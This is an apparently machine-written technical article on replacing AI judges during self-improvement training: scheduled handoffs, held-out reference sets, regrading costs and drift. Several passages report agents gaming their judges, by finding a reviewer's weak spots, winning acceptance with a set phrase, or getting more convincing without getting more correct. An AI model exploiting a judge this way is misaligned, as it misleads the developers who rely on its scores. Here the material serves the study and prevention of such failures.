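# Replacing an AI Judge During Training: Scheduled Handoffs, Held-Out Checks and the Risk of Drift

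## Why a training loop needs a judge that changes, but not at any moment

Developers improve many AI systems by trial and selection. A system produces work, a scoring procedure grades it, and the training loop keeps changes that raise the grade. Automatic grading is straightforward when a program can check the result, as with software that must pass tests. No program can check whether a research paper or a piece of advice is good, and people can hardly grade the thousands of attempts the loop may produce, so developers often use a second AI model, called the judge, to grade them.

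During a long training run, a model can improve beyond what its AI judge can reliably assess. Developers may then want a better judge, but changing the judge also changes what the scores mean. One option is to keep the judge fixed for a stretch of training and allow another model to replace it only at scheduled points, after a test on examples whose answers are already known.

### The loop

The agent is the system being improved. Improving it may mean changing its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or rewriting the code and prompts around a model whose weights stay fixed. The judge is the learned evaluator whose scores guide this improvement. A reward model is one kind of judge that gives each output a number. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

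Suppose an agent writes a full research paper from a title and an abstract, and a reviewing model accepts or rejects it. In one step of the loop, an altered copy of the agent writes twenty papers. The alteration might be a new instruction to support every claim with an experiment. If the reviewer accepts fourteen of the papers, up from eleven before the change, the altered copy becomes the starting point for the next alteration.

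In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system called RQGM and ran it on this pairing, among others. RQGM keeps an archive of variants and spends more attempts on the promising branches, but it uses the reviewer's verdicts in the same way. The pairing makes use of the fact that developers can check a reviewer against past accept and reject decisions on real papers, whereas no answer key exists for a paper that nobody has written yet.

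How far the loop can improve therefore depends on the reviewer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such loops, says they are limited by the quality of whatever signal stands in for human judgment.

### What goes wrong when the judge never changes

Suppose the same reviewer serves for the whole run. At first it accepts some papers and rejects others, and this tells the search which writers to keep. As the writers improve, their acceptance rates climb towards 100%, and two writers that both score 100% are equal as far as the search can tell, even if an expert would prefer one by a wide margin. This is saturation: the judge still gives scores, but they no longer separate better work from worse. (A reviewer that Iacob and colleagues left in place for a whole run ended by accepting every paper.)

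When training changes the agent's weights, the effect is visible in the arithmetic. One method, group relative policy optimization, has the agent answer the same task several times and computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge gives every answer the same score, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the weight update.

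In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used this method to train language models on tasks that a second model invented. They updated the judge every round in one run and kept it frozen in another. The frozen-judge run kept pace for three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the agent had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could tell apart. The curves fit that explanation, but a plateau on outside benchmarks does not by itself rule out other causes.

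*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an image model that shows a person wearing a chosen garment. The judge checked the images against a rubric. It marked 11 to 14% of the items as failed early in training, but only 3% when the reward peaked, which left little for further training to work on. The fail rate later rose to 19% as the reward collapsed.

Scores can also keep rising while the work stays the same or gets worse, which is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes it as overfitting to the reward function, so that the agent gets high scores without satisfying what people wanted. The reward model learned from the outputs of an earlier agent. Optimisation then pushes the agent towards outputs unlike those, for which the reward model has seen few or no examples, and some of its errors there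 raise the agent's score. In the paper-writing case, a reviewer might give too much credit for a confident tone. Writers that adopt the tone get more acceptances and the search keeps them, but their research is no better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard curve for this pattern, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* summarises as true quality peaking and then falling when a learned stand-in for it is optimised hard enough.

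A control experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) identifies the reward as the cause. When a model trained on a judge's verdicts, the judge's scores rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. With the same algorithm and data, but a reward for matching the correct answer exactly, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's scores hardly changed. Two judges from other model families, neither of which had supplied the reward, also accepted a growing share of the first model's wrong answers as it trained (from 48% to 57% for one judge and from 76% to 92% for the other). So switching to a different judge may not help much if nobody checks what the new one accepts.

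The same trouble can arise even when the agent doesn't exploit its judge. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains a proof about a loop that updates programs one after another, accepting an update only if it raises a score measured on a limited computing budget. The proof constructs a sequence in which every accepted update raises the measured score but lowers the true one. Over the whole run, the measured score rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. The proof shows that such a decline is possible but doesn't establish how common it is in practice.

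*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a fixed reward over the 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in one training run, and compared each answer with a key that the reward had no access to. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. A fixed judge can therefore stay reliable for a run of that length, at least on questions with definite answers. The case for replacing judges is strongest for long runs and for work that is hard to check.

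Saturation and overoptimisation can look the same from inside the training loop. A reviewer may accept every paper because the writers have become too good for it to tell their work apart, or because they have found its weak spots.

### Why replacing the judge freely is no cure

One remedy is to let the judge improve along with the agent, but switching whenever a better judge turns up makes scores hard to compare, because a score depends on both the agent and the judge. Iacob and colleagues had four reviewers grade the same hundred papers from one of their writers, and the acceptance rates were 5%, 31%, 40% and 86%. A run that switched from the strictest reviewer to the most generous would have recorded a rise from 5% to 86% on the same papers.

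The general case takes one line. Write $J_1(A_1)$ for the old writer's acceptance rate under the old reviewer and $J_2(A_2)$ for the new writer's rate under the new reviewer. Then

$$J_2(A_2) - J_1(A_1) = \big[J_2(A_2) - J_2(A_1)\big] + \big[J_2(A_1) - J_1(A_1)\big]$$

A change in the acceptance rate combines the difference between two writers under the same reviewer with the difference between two reviewers on the same writer. If the writer and reviewer both change at once, the loop records only the total. A rise in acceptance from 40% to 60% could then mean that the writer gained twenty points under an equally strict reviewer, that the writer stayed the same and the reviewer softened by twenty points, or that the writer got ten points worse while the reviewer softened by thirty.

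Companies that use a judge to monitor a finished product already face this problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a team that gets an alarm because its product's scores have fallen. The judge is a model behind another company's interface, and an unannounced update to it can shift the scores even when the product hasn't changed. If the team guesses wrong about the cause, it withdraws a working product or ships a broken one. Li's solution is to have the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed.

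Changing the judge also causes a problem for a search over many agents, because the search compares results gathered at different times. One writer may have eight acceptances out of ten from a lenient reviewer, and another six out of ten from a strict one. The search then wrongly ranks the first writer higher, and the tallies don't reveal the error. Worse, if the loop can pick whichever judge gives the best scores, the easiest way to raise them is to pick a more lenient judge. In a July 2026 post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the choice as one between a ceiling and "no floor". A fixed test limits how far the agents can improve, while a test that can change freely lets "improvement" mean anything.

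### Hold it still, then switch

The compromise has four steps.

1. Freeze the judge for a stretch of training or search. This stretch is an epoch (elsewhere in machine learning the word means one pass through a dataset, which is something else).
2. Compare the judge now in use, the incumbent, with candidate judges, the challengers, on a reference set: fixed examples that carry human or objective answers. For the reviewer these are real papers with known decisions. The RQGM paper calls this set the anchor.
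3. Replace the incumbent only at a handoff, the scheduled point between two epochs, and only if a challenger does better on the reference set. The decision to install the challenger is a promotion. On a tie the incumbent stays.
4. Discard the scores that depended on the replaced judge and keep the rest. A writer's acceptances go; a coding agent's results on executable tests remain valid. This is selective erasure.

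Freezing makes the equation's second bracket zero within an epoch, and erasure prevents the search from subtracting one judge's scores from another's. However, acceptance rates from different epochs are not comparable, so Iacob and colleagues name a best writer for each epoch and have fixed outside reviewers grade the winners after the search.

At a handoff, the RQGM compares judges by a best-belief score rather than by their raw success rates. This score is a cautious estimate, taken from a low quantile of the Beta distribution fitted to a judge's successes and failures. The distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given those results. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores lower than one that is right on 85 of 100, because ten examples leave more room for luck.

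The scheme has two optional parts. An adversarial pool holds agent outputs that a replaced judge accepted, and later judges earn credit for rejecting them. An audit set is another batch of labelled examples, which developers keep out of all promotion decisions and use to check the whole process afterwards.

### Where the scheme comes from

Freezing a judge for a round and then changing it predates the full scheme. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an agent's outputs, developers train a reward model on those comparisons, and the agent then trains against the reward model. Wolf and colleagues studied the iterated form, in which developers gather fresh comparisons on the latest agent's outputs and train a new reward model before each new round. They say developers first did this to fix reward models trained on too few high-scoring answers. In the procedure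 they describe, developers switch to the new reward model when the next round begins, without requiring it to beat the old one on held-out answers first.

The RQGM paper, which first appeared in June 2026, made that test an explicit condition and added a step that erases outdated scores. *VeriEvolve* (2026) discusses the RQGM alongside agents that revise their own benchmark while Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, stays fixed. It notes that in each of these designs, something external still validates the improved evaluator.

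*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports cases from robotics and driving where changing the judge helped. On two robot-arm tasks, refitting the reward model between rounds beat keeping the same one by 8 to 12 percentage points. In a driving project, an agent edited the judge's rubric whenever progress stalled, and human experts settled disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

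### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In the running example, the agent's score from the judge is the writer's acceptance rate. The judge's score on the reference set is the share of real papers on which the reviewer's verdict matches the known decision. The agent's true quality is what competent human readers would think of its papers, which the loop never measures.

A high reference score does not guarantee that the judge is right about the agent. Of the six reviewers that Iacob and colleagues tested on human-written papers, the most accurate, at 88%, also accepted 86% of the machine-written papers. Those papers may have been good, or the reviewer's skill may not have carried over to them, since the test included only human-written papers. No human experts graded the machine-written papers, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

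These gaps create two ways a judge can go wrong. One is drift, in which the judge's standard moves away from what its developers meant it to measure. For example, a reviewer slot drifts if each new reviewer gives a little more weight to fluent prose and a little less to sound experiments than the last.

Overfitting the judge means choosing a judge because it fits the particular reference examples, so that its score on them overstates its accuracy on other examples. If fifty equally good challenger judges grade the same hundred reference examples, the one with the highest score is ahead by luck.

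## Freezing the judge and choosing when it may change

Freezing a judge for an epoch means fixing everything that can affect its verdicts, which is more than the model behind it. Developers have to hold six things still:

- the model, meaning its weights, or its exact version if another company runs it
- the prompt and the rubric (the written standard that the judge applies)
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), the limit on answer length and the time allowed
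- the tools the judge can use, such as a search engine or a copy of the code under review
- the pass threshold, if the loop turns the judge's marks into a pass or a fail
- the way the loop picks the items that the judge scores

A small change to any of these can affect the scores. In one of the RQGM's coding runs, a code reviewer was instructed, "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass". Removing that line would probably have made the reviewer stricter, even with the same model. Tools can matter as much as instructions. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the first reviewer read the task and the proposed code change once and gave a verdict, while the last reviewer applied the change to a scratch copy of the project before deciding.

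The pass threshold can reverse a ranking. In the proof-writing run of Iacob and colleagues, a proof passed only if the grader gave it 7 out of 7. Three graders later marked proofs from the best RQGM prover and from a hand-built proof-writing system. The hand-built system earned full marks more often, 55.0% against 48.3%. With the same proofs and graders but a threshold of 6, the RQGM prover would have won by 61.7% to 55.0%.

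The choice of items has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of a writer's papers on easy topics and 40% on hard ones. If half the topics are easy, the writer's acceptance rate is 60%. If the loop drifts until three quarters of the topics are easy, the rate rises to 70% even though the writer hasn't improved.

When the agent and the judge share code, the freeze has to cover that code too. In the RQGM they share one workspace, and 83% of the accepted code edits on DeepSWE changed either parts that both of them used or both roles. Each edit in the RQGM produces a new copy of the workspace and leaves the existing one unchanged, so the frozen judge keeps the code it started with.

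### The formal condition

Each time the loop tests agent $a$ on task $d$, the agent produces an output $X$ and the judge accepts or rejects it. The overall chance of acceptance is

$$p_{a,d} = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_{a,d}}\big[K_d(\text{accept} \mid X)\big]$$

Here $P_{a,d}$ describes which outputs the agent produces on that task and how often, and $K_d(\text{accept} \mid X)$ is the probability that the judge accepts output $X$. Iacob and colleagues assume that both stay the same throughout an epoch, whatever the earlier results were, so each agent-task pair has a constant success probability during that epoch. They call this epoch-local stationarity.

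Suppose half of a writer's papers are strong and half are weak, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. The writer's success probability is then 0.5. The condition allows the reviewer to accept a paper once and reject it the next time, as long as the odds of acceptance don't change. But if the reviewer starts accepting 40% of the weak papers, the success probability rises to 0.6 and the condition fails, even though the writer hasn't changed.

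When the probabilities are constant, every test of an agent helps estimate the same average success rate. The measured rate approaches this average if the search spreads its tests evenly over the tasks. Each epoch is then an ordinary search with a fixed criterion, so results proved for such searches apply to it. The RQGM takes these results from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier self-improving system whose tests never change.

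The Gödel Machine is an idealized program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to the main HGM theorem, a search could match this ideal if it had exact values for how well each variant's descendants would perform. No real search has these values, so the RQGM has to estimate them. In practice, stationarity gives the search a well-defined target but doesn't guarantee that the search reaches it.

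The guarantees also do not carry over from one epoch to the next. Changing the judge changes the problem, so no theorem shows that the best writer of the fifth epoch is better than the best writer of the fourth.

### When the provider changes the model

Even if a loop freezes a judge's code and prompt, the underlying model may change if another company runs it. Most of the RQGM's main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the DeepSWE runs used GPT-6 Astra. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that provider updates or tools with varying results can weaken their stationarity assumption.

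Suppose an unannounced update halfway through an epoch raises a reviewer's acceptance rate from 40% to 60% on papers of the same quality. Two equally good writers each get a hundred tests. The older writer had 80 of its tests before the update and the newer one had 20, so their expected acceptance rates are 44% and 56%. The search will probably favor the newer writer, though it is no better. The loop keeps adding variants, and the newest ones always have the largest share of their tests after the update, so the error looks like steady progress.

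An unannounced change of judge is worse than a planned one, because the training loop doesn't detect it and keeps all the old scores. The safest protection is a model whose weights the developers hold themselves. The next best is a dated version that the provider promises not to alter. If neither is available, developers can regularly check the judge on labelled items, as *Who Drifted* proposes, and end the epoch if the results shift.

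### The RQGM loop, step by step

At the start of a run, the RQGM freezes a copy of each judge in the starting workspace and makes that copy the incumbent. A run may have several judges, each in its own slot, and the loop can replace one without changing the others.

The search then builds an archive of variants in a family tree. In the paper-writing run, each variant contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. At each step, the search either adds a variant or tests one. To add one, it chooses a parent whose descendants have done well, and the meta-agent edits a copy of that parent. To test one, it gives a variant a task from the role that has had the fewest tests.

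The search tests a writer by having the frozen reviewer accept or reject a new paper from it, and tests a variant's own reviewer on real papers with known decisions. Because these tests run throughout the epoch, possible new judges already have a track record by the handoff. The meta-agent can ask for results on a separate set of training items, but it never sees the results used to select variants and judges.

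The archive grows more slowly than the number of tests. The search adds a variant only while the archive holds no more than $N^{0.6}$ variants, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 12,288 tests, that allows about 285 variants.

After a set number of tests, the search reaches a handoff and runs the comparison described earlier, which includes only judges with at least five results on the reference set. If a challenger wins, the RQGM freezes it for the next epoch and erases the outdated scores. Otherwise, all scores remain valid and the search continues.

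### Spacing the handoffs

After each replacement, the new judge may have to regrade what the old one graded. The spacing of the handoffs determines how much work this can add.

The main RQGM runs have a budget of 12,288 evaluations, where an evaluation is one test of one variant on one task. Handoffs come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, doubling up to 8,192. (The first three can't change anything, since no challenger can have five results by then.) In the worst case, every handoff replaces the judge and the loop regrades every result so far. The total is

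$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 8{,}192 = 2^{14} - 1 = 16{,}383$$

With a handoff every 100 evaluations, there are 122 handoffs, and the worst case is

$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 122) = 750{,}300$$

That is 61 times the budget of the whole run, whereas the doubling schedule needs at most 1.3 times. If the judge could change after every evaluation, the worst case would be about 75 million.

In general, suppose each handoff comes $\rho$ times as late as the one before, with a total budget of $B$ evaluations. Iacob and colleagues prove that the regrading never exceeds

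$$\frac{\rho B}{\rho - 1}$$

which is $2B$ when the gaps double. With a handoff every $h$ evaluations, the worst case is roughly $B^2/2h$. The first grows in line with the budget and the second with its square. If the budget doubles to 24,576, the worst case on the doubling schedule also doubles, to 32,767, but the worst case with a handoff every 100 evaluations quadruples to about three million.

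Real runs should need much less regrading than either limit. The RQGM replaced its code reviewer only three times in a run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises. It also regrades an old variant only when the search returns to it, and it reuses the saved output, so only the judge has to run again. The comparison at a handoff uses results that the search has already collected. A run with a handoff every 100 evaluations but only three replacements would regrade at most 36,300 results, even if all three came at the end. Frequent handoffs add a lot of regrading only when they keep replacing the judge, but they also give a challenger more chances to win by luck.

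### The long last epoch

The doubling schedule has its longest gap at the end. The last handoff that can affect the search comes at evaluation 8,192, so the same judge stays in place for the final 4,096 evaluations, a third of the run. (The published pseudocode compares the judges once more when the budget runs out, but the search is over by then.) The agents are at their strongest in this final stretch, and they are more likely than before to have outgrown the judge or found its weak spots.

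It could be worse with a different budget. A run that stopped just before evaluation 16,384 would spend its last half without a handoff. Shorter gaps fix this but raise the limit on regrading, and the two are tied together. If the final stretch can take up at most a share $g$ of the run, then $g = 1 - 1/\rho$, and the limit on regrading is $B/g$. Halving the longest possible final stretch therefore doubles the limit. For a budget of 12,288:

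| Each handoff comes later by a factor of | Longest possible final stretch | Most results to regrade |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% of the run | 16,384 |
| 2 | 50% | 24,576 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 36,864 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 61,440 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 135,168 |

In their post about the system, Iacob and colleagues consider the long final stretch an advantage because the later, better judges guide more of the search. The DeepSWE run fits part of this argument. The last reviewer graded 1,181 of the 2,295 code changes graded by replacement reviewers, and it was also the most accurate on the reference set.

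However, the coder that won that run appeared after the run had used 587 million of its 2,877 million search tokens (the units of text a model processes). By then the RQGM had made only three of its eleven reviewer replacements. The best reviewer was later used for a long time, but no better coder emerged. This is a single run. Executable tests also guided the coder, so the late reviewer may matter more where no such tests exist.

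### Handoffs on demand and emergency stops

A loop could also trigger a handoff at signs of trouble rather than at a fixed point, for instance when the judge accepts nearly everything or progress stops. The driving project described earlier worked roughly like this, since its agent edited the judge's rubric whenever progress stalled.

Such a trigger responds when training stalls, but it can miss the more dangerous failure, in which the agent learns to exploit its judge. The agent's scores may then keep rising, so a trigger based on them would not fire. Detecting this failure requires information from outside the judge, such as human labels on a sample of the agent's recent outputs.

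False alarms matter less, because an alarm only starts a comparison with a possible replacement, and a sound judge can still be kept. A judge may accept nineteen papers out of twenty by luck, and a loop that checks constantly will sometimes raise an alarm for this reason.

Handoffs on demand can also lead to too much regrading. Developers could prevent this by allowing an extra handoff only when the number of evaluations has grown by at least 25% since the last one. The proof of the limit would still apply, because it depends only on how far apart the handoffs are, not on who chooses them. The limit would then be five times the budget. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this rule would permit one extra handoff in the final third, at evaluation 10,240 or later.

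An emergency stop is for a judge that is clearly broken, perhaps because its provider has changed the model or the agent has found a phrase that always wins acceptance. The urgent step is to stop using that judge's scores to choose agents, which doesn't require a replacement. The search can pause or continue on results that don't depend on the judge, such as executable tests. Replacing the judge with an untested challenger could introduce unknown faults.

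Afterwards, developers need to know which scores the fault affected. The RQGM stores the judge versions used for each result, which helps if the fault lies in a particular version. A silent update wouldn't change the recorded version, so the loop should also store the time of each score. Developers should decide in advance what counts as an emergency. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop a sound judge because its scores are disappointing.

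### Updating the judge at every step

Three systems from the first half of 2026 avoid long epochs and train the judge alongside the agent, a little at each step.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a frozen critic gives advice about problems the agent no longer has. Their system, ECHO, works in rounds. The agent attempts a task and receives a score. A critic writes eight separate pieces of advice, and the agent tries again with each one. The critic's reward depends on how far the advice raised the score:

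$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + 0.1}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + 0.1}\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, the critic earns more for improvements near the top. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns it 0.05, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The agent and the critic then both update their weights.

Li and colleagues tested ECHO on online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and search questions. A small language model averaged 70.6 with ordinary training, which uses no critic, and 77.9 with ECHO. With a frozen critic it averaged 69.5, slightly worse than with ordinary training. A second model showed the same pattern, averaging 74.1 with ordinary training, 79.0 with ECHO and 73.0 with a frozen critic. Most of the harm from the frozen critic was in the science experiments. On shopping, both models still scored higher with the frozen critic than with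 ordinary training.

The critic's advice also became more specific, as the argument implies. On the shopping tasks, advice about precise errors rose from 13% of the total early in training to 42% late in training, while general advice fell from 62% to 9%. ECHO took 11 to 25% more training time than the ordinary method.

This is good evidence that advice goes stale, but the critic in ECHO is an adviser, not a judge in the sense used here. The agent's score comes from a separate procedure that never changes. ECHO therefore shows the value of updating an adviser under a fixed scorer. Li and colleagues warn that if this scorer is biased, the critic may learn to give advice that suits that bias.

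*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring itself by training one model to answer questions and another to write the rubrics for grading the answers. Both use the same base model, each with a small set of added weights. At every step, the first model writes several answers, the second writes several rubrics, and a fixed third model checks each answer against each rubric. The answering model's reward for each answer is that answer's average score across the rubrics.

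The rubric writer earns part of its reward for rubrics that spread the answers' scores out. This addresses saturation directly, but a rubric that rewards a confident tone can also spread the scores out. So Ding and colleagues also reward the rubric writer for criteria that cover different qualities, for similarity to a ready-made rubric, and for advice that raises an answer's score on that rubric.

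EvoRubrics argues that updates between epochs are too slow to follow a quickly changing agent, and reports that its method beats both fixed rubrics and earlier methods that update them. Many of those earlier methods rely on a stronger outside model to rewrite the rubrics, so beating them doesn't show that the timing of updates made the difference. The same model checks answers in training and in the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning that model's preferences.

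Ding and colleagues report that a version of EvoRubrics without ready-made rubrics still brings gains. This version rewards a rubric when answers revised to fit it score better on that same rubric. This check is weak because a bad rubric can pass it as easily as a good one.

SCORE, from *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), goes further by training a single model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for grading them. As an evaluator, the model receives a higher reward when eight reports written for the same question reach similar conclusions. A fixed outside model adjusts the permitted criteria every five steps, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

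Zhu and colleagues compare SCORE with two standard training methods on a benchmark of research reports, using two base models in each of two report-writing systems. SCORE scored highest overall in all four cases. It beat group relative policy optimization, described earlier, by 1.8 to 16.9 points. Its lead over direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, was 3.9 points in one case and about half a point or less in the other three. GPT-5.2 was both the outside model that adjusted the criteria and the final grader, which could favour SCORE.

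Their other experiments show what can go wrong when a judge changes without a test. Training collapsed when they used ten reports per question instead of eight. Zhu and colleagues think the extra reports made both roles' updates more precise and therefore faster, so each role amplified the other's drift. In another experiment, they froze the report writer and let the evaluator keep learning. The evaluator found shallow criteria that produced very similar reports and avoided careful citation. This raised its reward but made the citations much worse, which shows that agreement between reports, though easy to measure, wasn't the same as quality.

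The dispute is partly about two different kinds of loop. The RQGM keeps scores for thousands of evaluations and compares variants tested at very different times, so the judge has to stay the same for long stretches. Group relative policy optimization compares only answers from the same group, graded at the same step, and then discards the scores, so the judge needs to stay fixed only for that step and there are no old scores to regrade. The main practical reason for spacing handoffs far apart therefore doesn't apply to these three systems.

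There is still good reason to test a new judge before using it. Small changes to the judge at each step can add up to a large one over thousands of steps, and developers may not notice if they never compare the judge with known answers. They could combine continuous updates with testing by training a challenger in the background and letting it grade the agent only after it passes a test. The experiments with frozen critics and rubrics don't rule this out, because they compare constant updates with no updates, not with tested replacements every few hundred steps.

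### Two older designs

Earlier systems had already tried both scheduled switching and testing before a switch. Deep Q-learning, which DeepMind used in 2015 to train programs to play Atari games, switches on a schedule without a test. A network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and training moves the estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

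Here $r$ is the reward the game has just given, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$ is an estimate of the reward that follows from taking action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. The estimate comes from the target network, an older copy of the same network with weights $\theta^-$. If it came from the current network, every update would also move the target. Training therefore keeps the copy fixed for many updates, then overwrites it with the current weights, whether or not they are better. A poor copy does limited harm, partly because every target includes the game's real reward.

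AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, added a test before one network could replace another. The best network so far played games against itself to produce training data, and a newer network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match between them. The test was used to choose which network would generate the games, but that network also judged how good each position was.

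Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the match and continually updated a single network, yet it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. Other details also changed, but the match was not essential. But the rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so real results keep correcting the network's judgment. A judge of research papers gets no such correction between its tests on the reference set.

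## Building the reference set of human or objective answers

A handoff installs whichever judge does best on the reference set, so the people who build the set largely decide what later judges will be good at. If its labels favour fluent papers, handoffs will select judges that favour them too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that, in the RQGM, noisy or biased labels let judges drift from epoch to epoch, and that even good labels limit a judge to the distinctions those labels make.

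### Where the answers come from

The easiest way to get dependable labels is to run a program. On DeepSWE, a code change is labelled good if it passes the benchmark's tests and bad otherwise. Tests are consistent, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. Final answers to mathematical problems have a similar weakness. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to compare final answers with a key, and the model agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. But a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning or a guess, so experts also graded complete proofs.

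IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs that AI models wrote for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An expert marked each proof from 0 to 7. To reduce noise, Luong and colleagues merge the marks into four classes: correct (7), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0).

An automatic grader can't simply replace the experts. Luong and colleagues built one that graded 14 models on hard problems, and its average marks for the models correlated at 0.93 with the experts' averages. On single proofs, however, it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional arguments. Averaging over thirty problems partly cancels such errors, but a label in the reference set applies to a single proof, so there is no averaging to reduce them.

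The labels should also match how the loop uses the judge. In the RQGM's proof run, a proof passes only with full marks, so the search depends on the grader telling "correct" from "almost". Exact-match scoring penalizes a grader just as much for confusing "incorrect" with "partial", an error that doesn't affect the search.

Past decisions are easy to collect. For *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 26,707 papers from the large machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, with the outcome for each. But a committee's decision is an imperfect measure of quality. When Zhao and colleagues used the human reviewers' scores to predict citations a year later, the average error was nearly 5.0, against 5.3 for guessing the average every time. Citations also reflect fashion, so this doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, but it does suggest that selecting judges by conference decisions would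 favour different judges than selecting them by citations.

For the Polyglot coding run, Iacob and colleagues used CRAVE, a collection of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that human reviewers had accepted or rejected. The four reference sets compare as follows:

| Set | Items | Source of the labels | Items for edits / promotion / audit | What the split keeps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
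| APReS | research papers | conference decisions | 100 / 100 / 100 | papers |
| IMO-GradingBench | model-written proofs | expert marks | 100 / 100 / 100 | single proofs |
| CRAVE | pull requests | human code review | 100 / 100 / 100 | CRAVE's own partitions |
| DeepSWE | model-written code changes | executable tests | 56 / 114 / 56 | whole repositories |

### Which items to include

In the APReS, CRAVE and DeepSWE sets, half the items are good and half are bad. IMO-GradingBench has roughly equal numbers in its four classes. Without such a balance, a useless judge can look competent. For example, if 80% of the items are good, a judge that accepts everything scores 80%.

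Balance also makes accuracy track what the loop needs from a judge. Let $q$ be the share of an agent's work that is good, $t$ the share of good work that the judge accepts, and $s$ the share of bad work that it rejects. The agent's acceptance rate is

$$qt + (1-q)(1-s) = (1-s) + q(t+s-1)$$

When the agent improves, its acceptance rate rises by $t+s-1$ times the rise in $q$. On a balanced set, the judge's accuracy is $(t+s)/2$, so a more accurate judge also gives a stronger signal.

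Suppose one judge accepts 95% of good work and rejects 60% of bad work, while another gets 80% of each right. On a balanced set, the second judge is more accurate, at 80% to the first's 77.5%. If the agent's share of good work rises by ten points, the second judge's acceptance rate rises by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and the first's by 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. On a set where three quarters of the items are good, the first judge would be more accurate, at 86% to 80%, even though its acceptance rate responds less to changes in the agent's work.

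Equal numbers of good and bad items don't remove every shortcut. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree, as Zhao and colleagues explain, so accepted papers in their collection are more likely than rejected ones to come from NeurIPS. A reviewer that recognised the NeurIPS template could score above 50% without assessing the research. Drawing equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each conference and year would remove this shortcut.

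In IMO-GradingBench, harder problems have fewer correct proofs, so a grader can improve its score somewhat by marking down any proof of a hard problem. Developers can limit this by including good and bad answers to the same problems.

The items also have to be hard enough to separate the candidate judges, because an item that every judge gets right doesn't affect their ranking. The six reviewers that Iacob and colleagues tested on APReS papers scored between 63% and 88%, which left room for both better and worse judges.

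Finally, the items should resemble what the agent produces now. The APReS set tests reviewers on human-written papers, but in the loop they grade machine-written ones. CRAVE has a similar mismatch. In the Polyglot run, the last code reviewer's instructions covered changes to build pipelines and files that look like credentials, which may help with pull requests to working software but seldom matter for programming exercises. Developers can narrow such gaps by having people label a sample of the agent's recent work and adding it to the set.

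### Three parts for three uses

Before the run starts, developers should divide the labelled examples into three parts:

- **Examples for edits.** The meta-agent can see where a judge went wrong on these and rewrite its instructions.
- **Examples for promotion.** These form the reference set itself. Whoever edits the judges never sees the results.
- **The audit set.** Nobody uses these examples until the run is over.

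If edits to a judge were based on the promotion examples, the judge could win by memorising their answers. Even if they weren't, the winner's promotion score may be partly due to luck. The audit set gives a fairer estimate, as long as nobody changes the judge in response to the results and then reuses the set.

The agent's own tasks need the same division. In the paper run, the writers received titles and abstracts from the same papers that the reviewers graded. Each paper was in the same part for both roles, so no audit paper was drafted or reviewed during the search. The parts have to match because the writer and reviewer share a workspace, and a lesson from one role's tasks can reach the other.

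### Why whole sources must stay together

Suppose three proofs of the same problem rely on the same tempting but false assumption, and one is in the examples used for edits, one in the promotion set and one in the audit set. After seeing the first proof, the meta-agent adds a warning about the assumption to the grader's instructions. The grader then catches the error in the other two proofs, so its promotion and audit scores both rise. It may be no better at grading a new problem, and the audit can't reveal this.

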